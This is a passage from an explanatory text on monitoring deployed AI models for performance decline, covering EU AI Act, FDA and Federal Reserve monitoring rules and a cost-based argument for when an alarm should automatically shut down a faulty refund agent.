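The hospital can avoid part of the problem by measuring the dangerous illness that the model is meant to reduce. The rate fell from 10% of patients to 4%, a clear improvement, but it could also fall because healthier patients arrived, so the hospital needs a comparison. It could introduce the model on different wards at different times and record which patients received extra care. The refund shop can get a comparison more easily by ignoring the agent's decision in a small random sample of cases and letting its staff decide. A hospital can't ethically withhold treatment from a random sample of patients.

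### What official rules require

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on their performance throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, requires providers to base this monitoring on a written plan and gives the European Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template.

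The same regulation postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk and set most of the requirements for them. These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The postponement doesn't include the monitoring duty in Article 72, which has formally applied since August 2026. But without the rules that define a high-risk system, that duty probably has little practical effect as of December 2026.

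Most systems already on the market when those rules begin to apply will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private lender's older model could therefore remain exempt even if changes in the economy made it less accurate.

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety. A law passed in December 2022 removes this requirement if the change follows a plan that the agency has already authorized. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) advises manufacturers to describe the planned changes, how they will develop and test them, and what effects they expect. With an authorized plan, a manufacturer could retrain a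 skin-cancer model every six months without a new application, as long as each version passed tests fixed in advance. The 2024 version of this guidance, which is not binding, covers both updates that software makes automatically and those that a person reviews.

This policy makes it easier to correct a model that has declined, but someone still has to notice the decline. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* describes a separate FDA draft, which recommends that manufacturers plan how to monitor performance after release. MedTech Dive reported that the agency was considering comments on the draft before issuing a final version. In August, the FDA (2026) also asked for public comments on how to monitor devices that use generative AI.

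Patryk Dabek and colleagues found that most makers of AI devices did not have a change plan between 2023 and 2025, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, mainly for American banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It replaced guidance from 2011. It advises banks to compare a model's outputs with real outcomes, to keep monitoring whether the model works as customers, products and markets change, and to examine risks across models that share data or assumptions. Reviewers should have the expertise to criticize a model, enough independence to stay objective and enough influence to get it changed.

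Regulators won't criticize a bank just for departing from this guidance, though they can act if poor management of its models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so it covers a bank's statistical credit model but not a language-model agent that answers the bank's customers. KPMG (2026) reports that the regulators plan to request information about such systems.

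Each of these policies largely lets the firm decide how quickly it must detect a decline. The Federal Reserve guidance also leaves the response open. If a model's errors stay outside the bank's own limits, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model.

### Automatic shutdown or human judgment

The best argument for automatic shutdown is that people can be too slow. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. An automatic limit on the firm's total position could have stopped the orders within minutes. Such a limit also takes effect before anyone who wants to continue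 the strategy can argue for an exception.

Supporters of human judgment point out that a threshold is based on only one number. A sudden rise in errors may come from a broken data feed, which an engineer can repair in ten minutes, and switching off a hospital's warning system may be more dangerous than leaving a weakened one running. People can also change their behaviour because of the threshold. In January 2016, China began to halt share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The rule ended trading early on two of its first four days, apparently in part because investors rushed to sell before a halt. The regulator then suspended it, saying it had done more harm than good.

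Whether to stop an agent while investigating an alarm depends on what stopping it would cost, what leaving it running could cost, and how likely the alarm is to be real. Suppose the refund shop's manager needs a day to investigate. If she stops the agent in the meantime, she pays her staff an extra $2,000 to do its work. If she leaves it running and the alarm is real, the agent makes 25 extra mistakes at $200 each, for a total of $5,000. Stopping at once is cheaper on average if the probability that the alarm is real exceeds 2,000/5,000, or 40%.

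If the agent fails about once every two years and the higher threshold gives one false alarm a decade, about 83% of alarms at that threshold are real, so the shop should make them shut the agent down automatically. Only about 9% of alarms at the lower threshold are real, so they should lead to more rechecks, and the manager should decide whether to shut the agent down. But if a faulty agent could cost the shop $1 million in a day, stopping it would be worthwhile at any probability of failure above 0.2%, so even an alarm at the lower threshold should shut it down automatically.
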